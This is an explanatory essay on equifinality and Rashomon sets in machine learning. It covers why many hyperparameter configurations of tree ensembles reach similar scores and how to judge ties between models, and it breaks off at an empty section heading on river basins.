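# Equifinality in machine learning simulations: why many hyperparameter settings reach similar test scores, and what that does to trust

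## What equifinality means for a model learned from data

Equifinality means that quite different models reproduce the same observations about equally well. The word comes from biology and reached computer modelling through hydrology. It now concerns anyone who trains a model on data and uses it as a simulation, either to reproduce a process such as river flow or to replace a slower simulator built from physical equations. A trained model that replaces a simulator is called a surrogate.

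In an invented example, an engineer wants to predict a river's daily flow from recent rainfall and soil moisture, and trains two gradient-boosted tree models with different hyperparameter settings. On days held out from training, both miss the true flow by 12 cubic metres per second on average. One model relies mostly on rainfall and the other mostly on soil moisture, but heavy rain and wet soil usually occurred together in the river's record, so their predictions rarely differed much. When a violent storm then falls on dry soil, the first model predicts a flow of 150 cubic metres per second and the second predicts 70. The engineer cannot tell from the test error alone which prediction to believe.

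### From sea urchins to rivers

In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin eggs, and each half grew into a whole larva, as *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* relates. Driesch took this as evidence that physics could not explain life, and that some soul-like factor guided the embryo towards its goal. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, gave a less mysterious account. In a closed system, such as planets in their orbits, the initial conditions fix the final state. An organism is an open system, which takes in and gives off matter, and an open system that settles into a steady state can reach the same one from different beginnings and by different routes. That is equifinality in its original sense. (Who coined the word is in dispute: Psi Encyclopedia's *Hans Driesch* credits Driesch, while *Demystifying programme theories of co-production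 in health and welfare* credits von Bertalanffy.)

Geomorphologists, who study landforms, used the word to mean that different processes and histories can produce similar hills and valleys, so an observer who has only the landform may be unable to tell what made it. The hydrologist Keith Beven applied this problem to environmental models in 1993. The fullest statement is *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005), which the *Journal of Hydrology* printed in March 2006. A hydrological model has parameters, numbers such as the rate at which soil drains, and modellers adjust them until the output matches measured flow. Beven argues that many parameter sets, and often many different model structures, can produce such a match, and that the usual data give no easy grounds for rejecting them.

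One of Beven's examples comes from geophysics. In 1968 Press drew five million random models of the Earth's interior and checked them against the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of seismic waves and 97 of its natural periods of vibration. The standard model of the day failed. Six of the random models passed every test, and three of those were rejected as physically implausible, so even very strict tests left more than one acceptable model.

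A group at the University of Arizona also found many good parameter sets but, unlike Beven, preferred to look for better ways of locating the best one. Beven concedes that a modeller can always avoid equifinality by reporting only the optimum, but objects that the optimum tends to move when the calibration period, the input errors or the measure of performance changes. Conventional error bars don't reveal the problem either, because under the usual statistical assumptions a long record makes the likelihood peak very sharply around the best parameter set. The calculated uncertainty is then small even if distant parameter sets fit nearly as well. For Beven, the ambiguity lies in the choice among representations of the river, though the river itself may respond quite simply.

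The thesis is hard to check on a real river because no one knows the river's true parameters. Modellers therefore also run "identical-twin" experiments, in which they use a simulator to produce target data from known parameter values and then search for those values. Fahad, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* with a process-based simulator, a much simplified model of large-scale turbulence in the atmosphere and oceans. They ran 17 searches that differed only in their first guess. Some first guesses had a loss (the number that measures misfit) more than 600% above the target's, but all 17 searches ended within 9% of the target's loss.

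The search did not recover all the parameters. One coefficient, which corrects the energy of the flow, clustered near a common value, but viscosity, drag and eddy diffusivity varied widely among solutions within 3% of the best loss. The Smagorinsky coefficient also varied, but the simulator's code never used it, so Fahad and colleagues rightly leave it out of the physical interpretation. They read the remaining spread as consistent with compensation, in which a change in one term offsets a change in another. Some of the spread may instead come from their search method, which tunes only the four parameters that most affect the loss and fixes the others after a single bounded step. The simulator is also very simple, and its two levels do not interact. Still, even though the equations were correct by construction, a close match to the target did not require the correct parameter values.

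### Training and scoring a tree ensemble

A model learned from data takes its structure from the training examples and has no physical quantity, such as a drainage rate or viscosity, to recover. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs ("did more than 20 millimetres of rain fall?"), and each path through the questions ends in a leaf. For a numerical outcome, a leaf's prediction is usually the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. The training algorithm chooses each question, or split, based on how much it reduces the error.

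Single decision trees are easy to read but only moderately accurate. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the predictions of many trees. In a random forest, the algorithm typically grows each tree on a random resample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each split. It then averages the trees' predictions, or takes a vote if the outcome is a category. The gain can be large. Breiman (2001), who developed the method, reports that on a letter-recognition dataset a single tree got 12.4% of test cases wrong and a forest got 3.4% wrong. Gradient boosting instead grows trees, usually small ones, in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of its correction before growing the next.

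That fraction is the learning rate, one of several hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training. Others are the number of trees, their maximum depth, the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf, the number of inputs considered at each split, and the share of the data that each tree sees. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Two models with the same configuration can still differ because the algorithm uses random numbers, which change with the seed.

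To compare configurations fairly, a modeller splits the data into three sets. The modeller grows the trees on the training set, uses the validation set to choose a configuration, and leaves the test set untouched until the choice is final, because the best validation score among many configurations is partly due to luck. When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The modeller splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, scores on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been held out once, and averages the ten scores.

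### Rashomon sets and underspecification

Breiman gave equifinality its best-known name in statistics, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. In Breiman's simplest example, a linear model uses five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. After removing a random 2–3% of the training data, Breiman could also get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different random starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

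These were small demonstrations, but Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say in *Position* that the effect occurs in many real datasets. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes that an analyst trying to infer nature's mechanism from a fitted model cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into an exact definition. The Rashomon set is

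R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε }

Here F is a class of models fixed in advance, for example all boosted-tree models with at most 1,000 trees. Z is a case, made up of the inputs and the true outcome; L is a model's loss on that case; and E is the average over the whole population of cases. Other models are compared with the reference model f_ref, and the tolerance ε is the largest gap that still counts as a tie. No one has data on the whole population, so in practice the average is taken over the available data. If the reference model for the river has an error of 12.0 and the tolerance is 0.2, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 12.2 or less. Models in the same set are called tied models. Predictive multiplicity occurs when tied models give different predictions for the same case, such as 150 and 70 for the storm on dry soil.

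The definition leaves several choices to the analyst. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that the set also depends on the loss function and the dataset. If the engineer replaces the average miss with the average squared miss, which gives more weight to badly predicted flood peaks, some models will enter the set and others will drop out. No one can list every boosted-tree model that F allows, so *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) works with an empirical model space, a limited collection of models. A practitioner who does the same has a sample of the Rashomon set, and models outside the sample may disagree more than those in it.

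Beven would set limits of acceptability beforehand, from the errors in the observations, and reject any model whose predictions fall outside them. All the models can fail such a test, as in a hydrological study Beven cites, where every parameter set missed 10 of 13 limits. By contrast, a Rashomon set that uses the best model as its reference always contains at least that model. Its members are about as good as the best model available, which may not be good enough.

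D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data from the training domain. If the procedure selects only by that score, its choice among them is arbitrary. Their main evidence comes from neural networks, where changing the random seed alone altered behaviour outside the training domain while the held-out score stayed the same. They explicitly connect their work to Rashomon sets, and the two ideas overlap closely, because an underspecified procedure returns one member of the set without showing the user that others were available.

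### Describing what a model relies on

The engineer needs a measure such as permutation importance to say that one river model relies on rainfall and the other on soil moisture. To calculate it, they compute a model's error, shuffle one input's values among the cases while leaving the other inputs alone, and compute the error again. The rise in error is that input's permutation importance. *Challenges in applying machine learning models for hydrological inference* (Schmidt, Heße and colleagues, 2020) sets out these steps for a study of German floods.

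Suppose shuffling rainfall raises the first model's error from 12 to 30, while shuffling soil moisture raises it only to 14. For the second model, the figures are 17 and 26. Fisher and colleagues divide the error after shuffling by the error before it, and call this ratio model reliance. The first model's reliance on rainfall is then 30/12, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean no reliance. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when a model treats an input as raising the outcome although the input lowers it.

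Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over many cases, while SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory, divides a single prediction among the inputs. Suppose the first model's average prediction over all days is 40. Given only the storm's rainfall, with soil moisture averaged out, it would predict 170. Given only the dry soil, it would predict 30, and given both, 150. Rainfall adds 130 if it enters first (from 40 to 170) and 120 if it enters second (from 30 to 150), so its contribution is the average, 125. The same calculation gives soil moisture a contribution of −15, and 40 + 125 − 15 equals the prediction of 150. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could enter. For the second model, the contributions might be 55 and −25, which add to an average of 40 to give its prediction of 70.

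Both methods describe the model. Neither can establish how much rainfall matters to the river.

### Three meanings of "correct"

People who ask whether a model is correct may mean any of three things, and tied models can match on one but differ widely on another.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts similar cases well, meaning new days on the same river, under the same climate, with the same instruments. An ordinary test score measures this. According to D'Amour and colleagues, such a score supports a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Because the guarantee is only about the aggregate, a model can keep its average error of 12 and still be badly wrong on the rare storm over dry ground.

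A stronger claim is that the model predicts well under changed conditions, such as a warmer climate in which summer storms fall on dry soil more often, or a neighbouring town's river. A stress test checks this claim by evaluating the model on cases chosen to differ from the training data in a known way. Such a test can distinguish the engineer's two models if records of storms on dry soil are available.

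The most demanding claim is that the model relies on the relations that cause the outcome. A planner who asks how far the flood peak would fall if farmers drained their fields needs this claim to be true, because the record may contain no such intervention. Good predictions under one change of conditions do not establish it, since the model may rely on a proxy that changed along with the true cause.

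These meanings can conflict. D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks were informative on similar images, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. But in a clinic where the model makes the first assessment, no one has drawn the marks yet. The best-scoring model is then the wrong one, and D'Amour and colleagues treat such cases as a structural failure, separate from underspecification. Under equifinality, by contrast, a model that relies on the right relations may already be among those with tied scores, but the ordinary test score doesn't distinguish it from the others.

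## Why many hyperparameter settings reach the same score

A modeller who tunes a tree ensemble often finds dozens of configurations with almost the same score. Some of them produce nearly the same function, so it makes little difference which one the modeller keeps. Others produce different functions that the modeller cannot tell apart with the available data, and these are the ties that matter for equifinality. Ties occur because hyperparameters offset one another, extra trees stop improving the score, noise in the outcome limits every model's score, and correlated inputs can replace each other.

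### How hyperparameters offset one another

In gradient boosting, each round updates the prediction for a case with inputs x:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + v · h_m(x)

Here F_m is the model after m rounds, v is the learning rate, and h_m is the new tree, which fits the residuals (the remaining errors). Suppose for simplicity that each tree reproduces the residuals exactly. Each round then removes a fraction v of the remaining error, so after M rounds a fraction (1 − v)^M of the original error remains and the model has fitted the other 1 − (1 − v)^M.

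| Learning rate v | Rounds needed to fit about 99% | Share fitted after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 99.997% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 460 | 63.4% |

The number of rounds needed is close to 4.6/v, where v is the learning rate, so halving v roughly doubles the number of rounds. A search over both hyperparameters will therefore find a band of configurations that fit the data equally closely.

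Dombry and Duchamps (2021) proved in *Infinitesimal gradient boosting* that as the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the number of trees grows to match, the model converges to the solution of a differential equation. *Behavior of linear L2-boosting algorithms in the vanishing learning rate asymptotic* (2020) treats squared error with linear models in place of trees, which is closer to the simple case above. In that simple case, the share fitted approaches 1 − e^(−t), where t = vM. Once the learning rate is small, halving it again and doubling the rounds gives nearly the same function.

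With ordinary trees the functions are similar but not identical. A real tree only approximates the residuals, and it uses whichever split reduces the error most, even if the margin is tiny. If a split on rainfall would reduce the error by 100 units and a split on soil moisture by 99, the tree splits on rainfall, but a small change in the residuals could reverse that choice. A round at v = 0.1 changes the residuals more than a round at v = 0.01, so the switch can happen at a different point in training, and every later tree is then fitted to different residuals. Dombry and Duchamps avoided these abrupt switches by using trees that pick splits at random, with better splits more likely. *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* (2026) explains that the theory depends on the continuity these randomized trees provide, so the result does not strictly cover the trees in standard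 software.

Tree depth and leaf penalties can also offset each other. Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022), in *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*, write out the penalty that XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, adds to the training loss for each tree:

Ω = γT + (λ/2) Σ w_j² + α Σ |w_j|

T is the number of leaves, w_j is the value that leaf j adds to a prediction, and γ, λ and α are hyperparameters. If the loss is half the squared error and α is zero, the best value for a leaf with n cases is the sum of their residuals divided by n + λ. A leaf with 10 cases whose residuals average 5 has a value of 5 without a penalty and 50/20, or 2.5, with λ = 10. With the same penalty, the value of a leaf with 1,000 cases and the same average drops only to 5,000/1,010, or 4.95. The penalty therefore shrinks the values of small leaves much more than those of large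 ones. Since the extra levels of a deep tree consist mostly of small leaves, a deep tree with a heavy penalty can behave much like a shallow tree with a light one.

Early stopping automatically adjusts the number of training rounds to suit the learning rate. The modeller sets a maximum number of rounds, and the software stops training once the validation error has not improved for, say, 20 rounds in a row. A model with a low learning rate therefore trains for more rounds. If the maximum is high enough, this adjustment makes the scores look nearly flat across learning rates.

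Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested how these hyperparameters interact by training 6,250 XGBoost configurations on each of three datasets: home loans, personal credit lines and hourly bike rentals. Their grid had ten learning rates and five values each for the number of trees, the depth, λ and α. Among the 50 best configurations for each dataset, the strongest correlations were between learning rate, depth and number of trees. On the two loan datasets, models with low learning rates needed more trees or deeper ones to do well. The bike data showed this trade-off only partly, because the best models had high values of all three hyperparameters, and the researchers suspect that their grid was too small for that dataset. On the home-loan and bike data, the best models also tended to use either a high λ or a high α, but not both.

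### Why extra trees stop helping a forest

In a random forest, averaging the trees reduces variance, meaning how much a prediction would change if the modeller drew a new training set and grew the forest again. Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues (2026), in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates*, give the standard formula. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

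ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Only the second term depends on the number of trees. With ρ = 0.3 and σ² = 1, the variance is 1 for a single tree, 0.37 for ten trees, 0.3035 for 200 and 0.3007 for 1,000. Going from 200 to 1,000 trees takes five times as much computation but lowers the variance by less than 1%, and no number of trees can bring it below 0.3.

The modeller can lower that floor by making the trees less alike, for example by letting the algorithm consider fewer inputs at each split, but this usually makes the individual trees worse. If ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.25 while σ² rises from 1 to 1.2, the floor is still 0.3, so two forests with quite different trees can tie. A tie between a forest of 200 trees and one of 1,000 is less interesting because, with the same training data and all other settings equal, both approach the same average and make almost the same predictions.

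Measurements match the formula. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that average performance did not vary with the number of trees once a forest had more than about 100. When scores are nearly flat, small accidents in the data can greatly change the best-scoring number of trees, so recommended values vary widely. Bilolikar, More and colleagues (2023), in *How to Out-Perform Default Random Forest Regression*, looked for settings that work well across 151 hydrological datasets and arrived at 780 trees under one measure of accuracy and 49 under another.

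### How noise limits the score

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcome, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. Suppose that 20% of the variance in a river's daily flow comes from things that none of the inputs records, such as errors in the flow gauge. Even someone who knew the exact relation between the inputs and the flow could then expect an R² of only 0.80 on new data, although the score on a small test set may be a little higher by chance. Tuning cannot raise this limit, but a new input might if it carries information about the remaining 20%.

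Good models have similar scores just below the ceiling. A model whose mean squared distance from the true relation is 1% of the outcome's variance scores 0.79, and one at 2% scores 0.78. Two models that both score 0.79 can still make different predictions. Each model's predictions are typically a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation from the true relation, so if the two models err in opposite directions, their predictions are typically a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

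Whether noise also creates more ties depends on the loss. Under squared error, independent noise adds the same amount to every model's expected error, so the gaps between models do not change. When the outcome is a yes-or-no label and the score is the share of wrong answers, noise shrinks the gaps. For example, if one classifier is wrong on 10% of cases and another on 15%, flipping 20% of the labels at random raises their expected error rates to 26% and 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so with a tolerance of four points the second classifier now belongs to the Rashomon set.

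Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise also has an effect through the models analysts choose. Noisy labels raise the variance of the loss, which widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data. An analyst who notices this gap in cross-validation moves to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees, where a larger fraction of the models perform close to the best one. This fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, falls as trees get deeper because each added level creates many more bad trees than good ones.

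They support each step with proofs, experiments or both. As they added label noise, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees and boosted models with fewer trees. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they increased the depth of the trees from one level to seven. But the ratio is a fraction of the models in a class, and a simpler class contains fewer models, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that more models are tied.

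A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the number of ties, because it kept the class of models fixed. Semenova and colleagues took 12 datasets, flipped up to a quarter of the labels, and listed every tree in the Rashomon set among sparse decision trees of depth four. On average, the set grew as the noise increased. Its trees' predictions also became more varied on most of the datasets, but stayed about as varied on two. More variety is to be expected, because when the best model makes more mistakes, there are more ways to do almost as well with different predictions. They also prove an upper limit on this disagreement. With a tolerance of one percentage point, tied models can disagree on at most about 13% of cases on average if the best error rate is 5%, and on at most about 40% if it is 25%.

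This is good evidence that noise produces ties among small classification trees, but weaker evidence about a boosted model of river flow. Semenova and colleagues say that the link rests mostly on experiments, since they have no lower bound on the variety of predictions, and that it is unclear how to extend the results to some other losses. Their theorem for numerical outcomes covers a form of linear regression with noise in the inputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes more broadly that noise can bring models of widely differing complexity into one large Rashomon set.

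### Inputs that carry the same information

If soil moisture were always exactly proportional to rainfall, a model could use either input and make the same predictions, so both versions would score the same on any metric. Real inputs are rarely exactly proportional, but when two are strongly correlated, replacing one with the other lowers accuracy a little, often too little to detect given the score's sampling error.

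How a model chooses between correlated inputs can depend on a hyperparameter that seems unrelated to them. In an invented example, rainfall and soil moisture each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and flow equals 0.51 × rainfall + 0.49 × soil moisture. To keep the arithmetic short, each boosting round fits a straight line instead of a tree. Each round uses whichever input is more closely related to the residuals and adds a fraction v of the line to the model.

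With v = 1, the first round uses rainfall and produces the model 0.951 × rainfall, which accounts for 95.2% of the variance in flow. With v = 0.1, each round takes only a small step, and the other input is then often more strongly related to the remaining error. The rounds switch between the two inputs, and after 15 rounds the model is about 0.39 × rainfall + 0.39 × soil moisture, which accounts for 95.0% of the variance. The two models fit almost equally well, but on a day with rainfall three standard deviations above its mean and soil moisture two below, the first predicts 2.85 and the second about 0.4. The true value is 0.55.

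If training continued without noise, both models would eventually reach the true weights. On real data the modeller has to stop earlier, because later rounds increasingly fit noise. How each model divides weight between the inputs at that point depends partly on the learning rate.

The number of inputs a random forest considers at each split has a similar effect. If the algorithm can always choose between rainfall and soil moisture, it will use the slightly better one for most of the important splits. If it can consider only one randomly chosen input at a time, it has to use soil moisture whenever rainfall is not selected. The two forests can score about the same on ordinary days but rely on the inputs in different proportions.

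### How wide the plateaus are

In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) evaluated more than 11 million configurations of six kinds of model, including random forests and two boosting libraries, on 63 datasets to study how scores vary across the whole range of settings. A small change in a configuration generally changed its score only slightly, and the good configurations formed a plateau that became flatter towards the best one. They chose their grids to concentrate on promising regions, so the plateau would take up a smaller share of all possible settings than of those tested.

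The size of the plateau varies greatly between datasets. In *ExaTune*, Dick and Lonsway (2026) evaluated every point on eight grids and counted the configurations within 0.05 of the best score. For gradient boosting on California house prices, 54.5% of 51,480 configurations qualified. The share was 21.6% for a random forest on the UCI Adult dataset and 12.7% for XGBoost on Titanic passenger data. For XGBoost on gestational diabetes, it was under 0.1%, or fewer than five of 4,862 configurations.

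These shares are better for comparing datasets than for counting ties. The house-price grid uses squared error and the others use a classification score, so a difference of 0.05 does not mean the same thing in both. The 0.05 threshold also probably refers to a rescaled score. Averaged over seven datasets, a random search of 100 configurations came within 0.0022 of the best score, which would be very unlikely if fewer than five of the diabetes configurations lay within 0.05 of the best before rescaling.

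Another way to look for a plateau is to measure how much tuning improves on a library's default settings. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, did this on 38 classification datasets using AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Tuning raised the AUC of random forests by 0.010 on average and that of XGBoost by 0.043. They then looked for better defaults, a single configuration per algorithm that did well across all the datasets. Tuning gained only 0.006 over these defaults for forests and 0.014 for XGBoost. Tuning only the number of trees in a forest gained 0.001.

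In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) similarly found on 59 datasets that leaving particular hyperparameters at a good default was no worse than tuning them, and sometimes better than a short search.

A small gain from tuning is only indirect evidence of a plateau, since it shows that one sensible configuration is close to the best but not how many others are. Tuning also helped much more on some datasets than it did on average. The XGBoost results show that a poor default can noticeably lower the score.

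Comparisons of this kind remain standard. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, began with 16 models and 51 datasets. It scores methods with default settings, after tuning, and after combining tuned models, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). Boosted trees once stood out more, but *TabArena* found that some neural networks, and on small datasets some pretrained models, match or beat them. A modeller may therefore find near-ties between different families of models as well as between configurations of one family.

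In hydrology, the size of the gain depends on the measure. Bilolikar and colleagues compared six methods by running forests and XGBoost with three kinds of settings: the defaults, the better defaults from Probst and colleagues, and settings that another model recommended for each dataset. On their first measure, Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (which has the same formula as R²), the consistent gains over a default forest were small, though a few exceeded 0.1. Default XGBoost scored lowest on 98 of the 151 datasets.

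Their second measure, Kling–Gupta efficiency, combines the correlation between predictions and observations with how well they match in mean and variability. On this measure, the default forest came last on 117 datasets and first on none, and the median gains over it ranged from about 0.05 to almost 0.1. One likely reason is that averaging many trees pulls predictions towards the middle, which this measure penalizes directly. Some of the differences must also be due to luck, because the smallest datasets had only 94 river catchments, leaving about 19 for testing.

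### A plateau that depended on the data split

Al Mansoori, Shaik and Sivaramakrishnan (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Predictive Modeling of Infrared Spectroscopic Data*, report one of the flattest plateaus. They heated bitumen, a thick form of petroleum, to various temperatures for various times, and trained models to reproduce the infrared spectra of the products, aiming to replace slow laboratory measurements. They varied the number of boosted trees from 100 to 300, the tree depth from 7 to 24 and the learning rate from 0.2 to 1. Every configuration they plotted had a test R² above 98.8%, and the best reached 99.66%.

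For this result, Al Mansoori and colleagues split 61,740 data points at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each spectrum is a curve made up of many points, so a random split puts points from the same spectrum in both sets. The test then mostly measures how well the model fills small gaps in curves it has already learned. A much simpler method, averaging the two most similar training points, reached an R² of 99.58%, which supports this interpretation.

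They also ran tests in which they held out whole temperatures, and these were harder.

| Training temperatures (°C) | Test temperatures (°C) | Best forest, R² | Best boosted model, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, random split of points | All | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 25, 350, 400 | 300, 380, 420 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| 350, 380, 400 | 25, 300, 420 | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| 25, 300, 350, 380 | 400, 420 | 79.8% | 80.6% |

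Forests and boosted models were 0.3 percentage points apart under the random split and 17 points apart in the third test. The best boosting settings also changed, from a depth of about 9 and a learning rate near 0.2 under the random split to a depth of 2 in the third test and a depth of 20 with a learning rate of 1 in the last. Al Mansoori and colleagues chose the best settings by their scores on the test temperatures, so even the lower figures are somewhat optimistic.

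Some of the plateau remained in the third test, where the boosted configurations discussed scored between about 91.3% and 91.9% before a final automated search raised the best score to 92.2%. But forests and boosted models nearly tied under the random split largely because that test was easy.

### When scores do not tie

Scores stop being similar when one setting is so extreme that nothing else in the search range can offset it, as with a very small forest. In the variance formula above, five trees have a variance of 0.44, nearly 50% higher than 200 trees, which is enough to affect the score.

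A low learning rate without enough rounds has the same result. At v = 0.01, the idealized model has fitted only 63% of the error after 100 rounds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues allowed at most 500 trees. They removed all 625 models with a learning rate of 0.01 before analysing which hyperparameters mattered, because some performed so badly that they would have hidden every other effect. They also found that forests trained on the bike data did poorly when the algorithm could use only three of the 11 inputs at a time, because the trees often missed the important ones.

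Settings that work well elsewhere may not suit a small training set. Teodoru and colleagues trained surrogates on as few as 300 calculated slopes. By default, their boosting software stops after 100 rounds and requires at least 20 cases in each leaf, which limits a tree trained on 300 cases to 15 leaves. They judged these defaults too restrictive and extended their grid until the chosen values were no longer at its edge or the score had levelled off. For the number of rounds, they tested values from 2,000 to 8,000.

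Whether a penalty is extreme depends on the other settings. With λ = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, the earlier leaf with 10 cases closes about 0.1% of the remaining gap per round, so 100 rounds close only about 9% of the original gap. Yet for Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, Bilolikar and colleagues recommend a λ of about 1,019 as a general default, combined with a learning rate of 0.029 and 4,942 rounds. With these settings, a leaf with 250 cases closes about 0.6% of the remaining gap per round, and thousands of rounds make up for the small steps. The recommended λ and number of rounds are both close to the upper limits of their search, 1,024 and 5,000, so better values may lie beyond those limits.

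## Deciding which scores are equal and collecting the models

A modeller who has found many good scores must choose a tolerance, which sets how far a score can be from the best and still count as equal. If the tolerance is too wide, the Rashomon set includes worse models, whose odd predictions look like genuine ambiguity. The set may shrink to one model that scored best on the validation data by chance if the tolerance is too narrow.

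### Fixed margins

Many analysts treat models as equal if their error is within a set percentage of the best model's. Breiman counted regression equations within 1% of the lowest error, and Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) used the common choice of 5% in *CASHomon Sets*. Suppose the best classifier makes 300 mistakes on 2,000 test cases, an error of 15%. A 1% margin then includes models with up to three more mistakes, and a 5% margin includes those with up to 15 more.

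A percentage margin shrinks as the best model improves. If the best classifier makes only 40 mistakes, a 5% margin allows two more, and if it makes none, the margin is zero. An absolute margin avoids this problem. Hydrologists have used 0.05 on the Kling–Gupta scale, where a perfect simulation scores 1. Knoben, Raman and colleagues cite two earlier results for process-based models that used this margin in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*. In most of 559 river basins in the United States, between 2 and 28 of 36 models came within 0.05 of the best. A search through about 7,500 automatically built models found at least 378 within 0.05 of the best in each of 12 catchments.

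A fixed margin makes sense when it reflects how people will use the model. A forecaster who would issue the same flood warnings with an average error of 12.0 or 12.2 cubic metres per second can reasonably treat the two scores as equal. But the margin is the same for 100 test cases as for 100,000, so it doesn't show whether a measured gap is real.

### Margins based on sampling error

A score computed on a limited number of test cases would change if the modeller drew different cases. For an accuracy of 85% on 2,000 cases, the standard error is

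√(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. The 5% margin above corresponds to 0.75 points of accuracy, about one standard error. The 1% margin is less than a fifth of one.

This standard error applies to a single model. Two models tested on the same cases share much of their luck, since an easy test set helps both. To compare them, the modeller can ignore the cases that both get right or both get wrong and count the rest. Suppose the models differ in correctness on 100 of the 2,000 cases, and model A is right on 55 of these and model B on 45. Model A's lead is 10 cases in 2,000, or 0.5 points. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 100 cases would be like a coin toss, and the lead divided by its standard error would be

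z = (55 − 45) / √100 = 1

A lead at least this large, for either model, would occur by chance about a third of the time. Model A would have to win 60 to 40, a lead of one point, to reach the conventional threshold of z = 2.

The standard error of the gap depends on how many test cases the models differ on. With 100 such cases it is 0.5 points. With 400 it is one point, and model A would then need a two-point lead. Sampling error therefore makes models harder to rank the more they differ.

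A small z does not show that two models are equal. In the example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 1.5 points, so a lead large enough to matter is still possible. With 200,000 test cases and the same proportions, z would be 10, which would establish the half-point lead, but that lead might still be too small to affect any decision.

It is therefore better to set the tolerance according to the model's use and then check whether the data are good enough to apply it. If the whole interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, the models are tied. If the whole interval lies beyond it, one model is worse. If the interval lies partly within the tolerance and partly beyond it, the result is inconclusive, and the modeller should keep the model as a possible tie because nothing has ruled it out.

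### Comparing scores from cross-validation

Cross-validation produces a score for every fold, and it is tempting to treat those scores as independent repetitions. In five-fold cross-validation, however, any two training sets have three-quarters of their cases in common, and repeating the procedure with new splits reuses the same data. An ordinary t-test on the folds therefore understates the uncertainty. The standard correction enlarges the variance:

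t = d̄ / √[(1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²]

Here d̄ is the average difference between the two models' scores, s² is the variance of that difference across folds, J is the number of folds, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training cases in a fold. The ordinary test multiplies s² by only 1/J. Three repeats of five-fold cross-validation give 15 folds, each with a quarter as many test cases as training cases, so the multiplier rises from 0.067 to 0.317 and the standard error becomes 2.2 times as large.

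Gören, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of nutrient-based NOVA food classification under profile-separated nested validation*, used a corrected test of this kind. They trained models on data from 2,484 foods to predict which of four processing levels a food belongs to from 99 nutrient measurements. They put foods with identical nutrient values in the same fold, so no model was tested on a food whose values matched those of a training food. They chose the hyperparameters by a separate cross-validation inside each training set.

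Their main score was macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class, then averages the classes with equal weight. Gradient boosting scored 0.814 and the random forest 0.788. The corrected t for this difference of 0.026 was 1.34, with a p-value of 0.203 after adjusting for four comparisons. If Gören and colleagues applied the formula above, an ordinary test on the same folds would have given a t of about 2.9 and a p-value near 0.01, and boosting would have appeared clearly better.

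The result is inconclusive because the reported figures imply a 95% interval for boosting's lead of roughly −0.02 to 0.07. Boosting may well be better by a useful amount. The interval is wide partly because the rarest class has only 50 foods, about ten per test fold, but counts for a quarter of the score. The corrected test did find a significant difference between boosting and both a support vector machine (which scored 0.723) and logistic regression (0.611). The hyperparameters could change from fold to fold, so the comparison is between two training procedures, and a modeller would still have to check the individual configurations for ties.

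### Thirty-six models in 555 river basins

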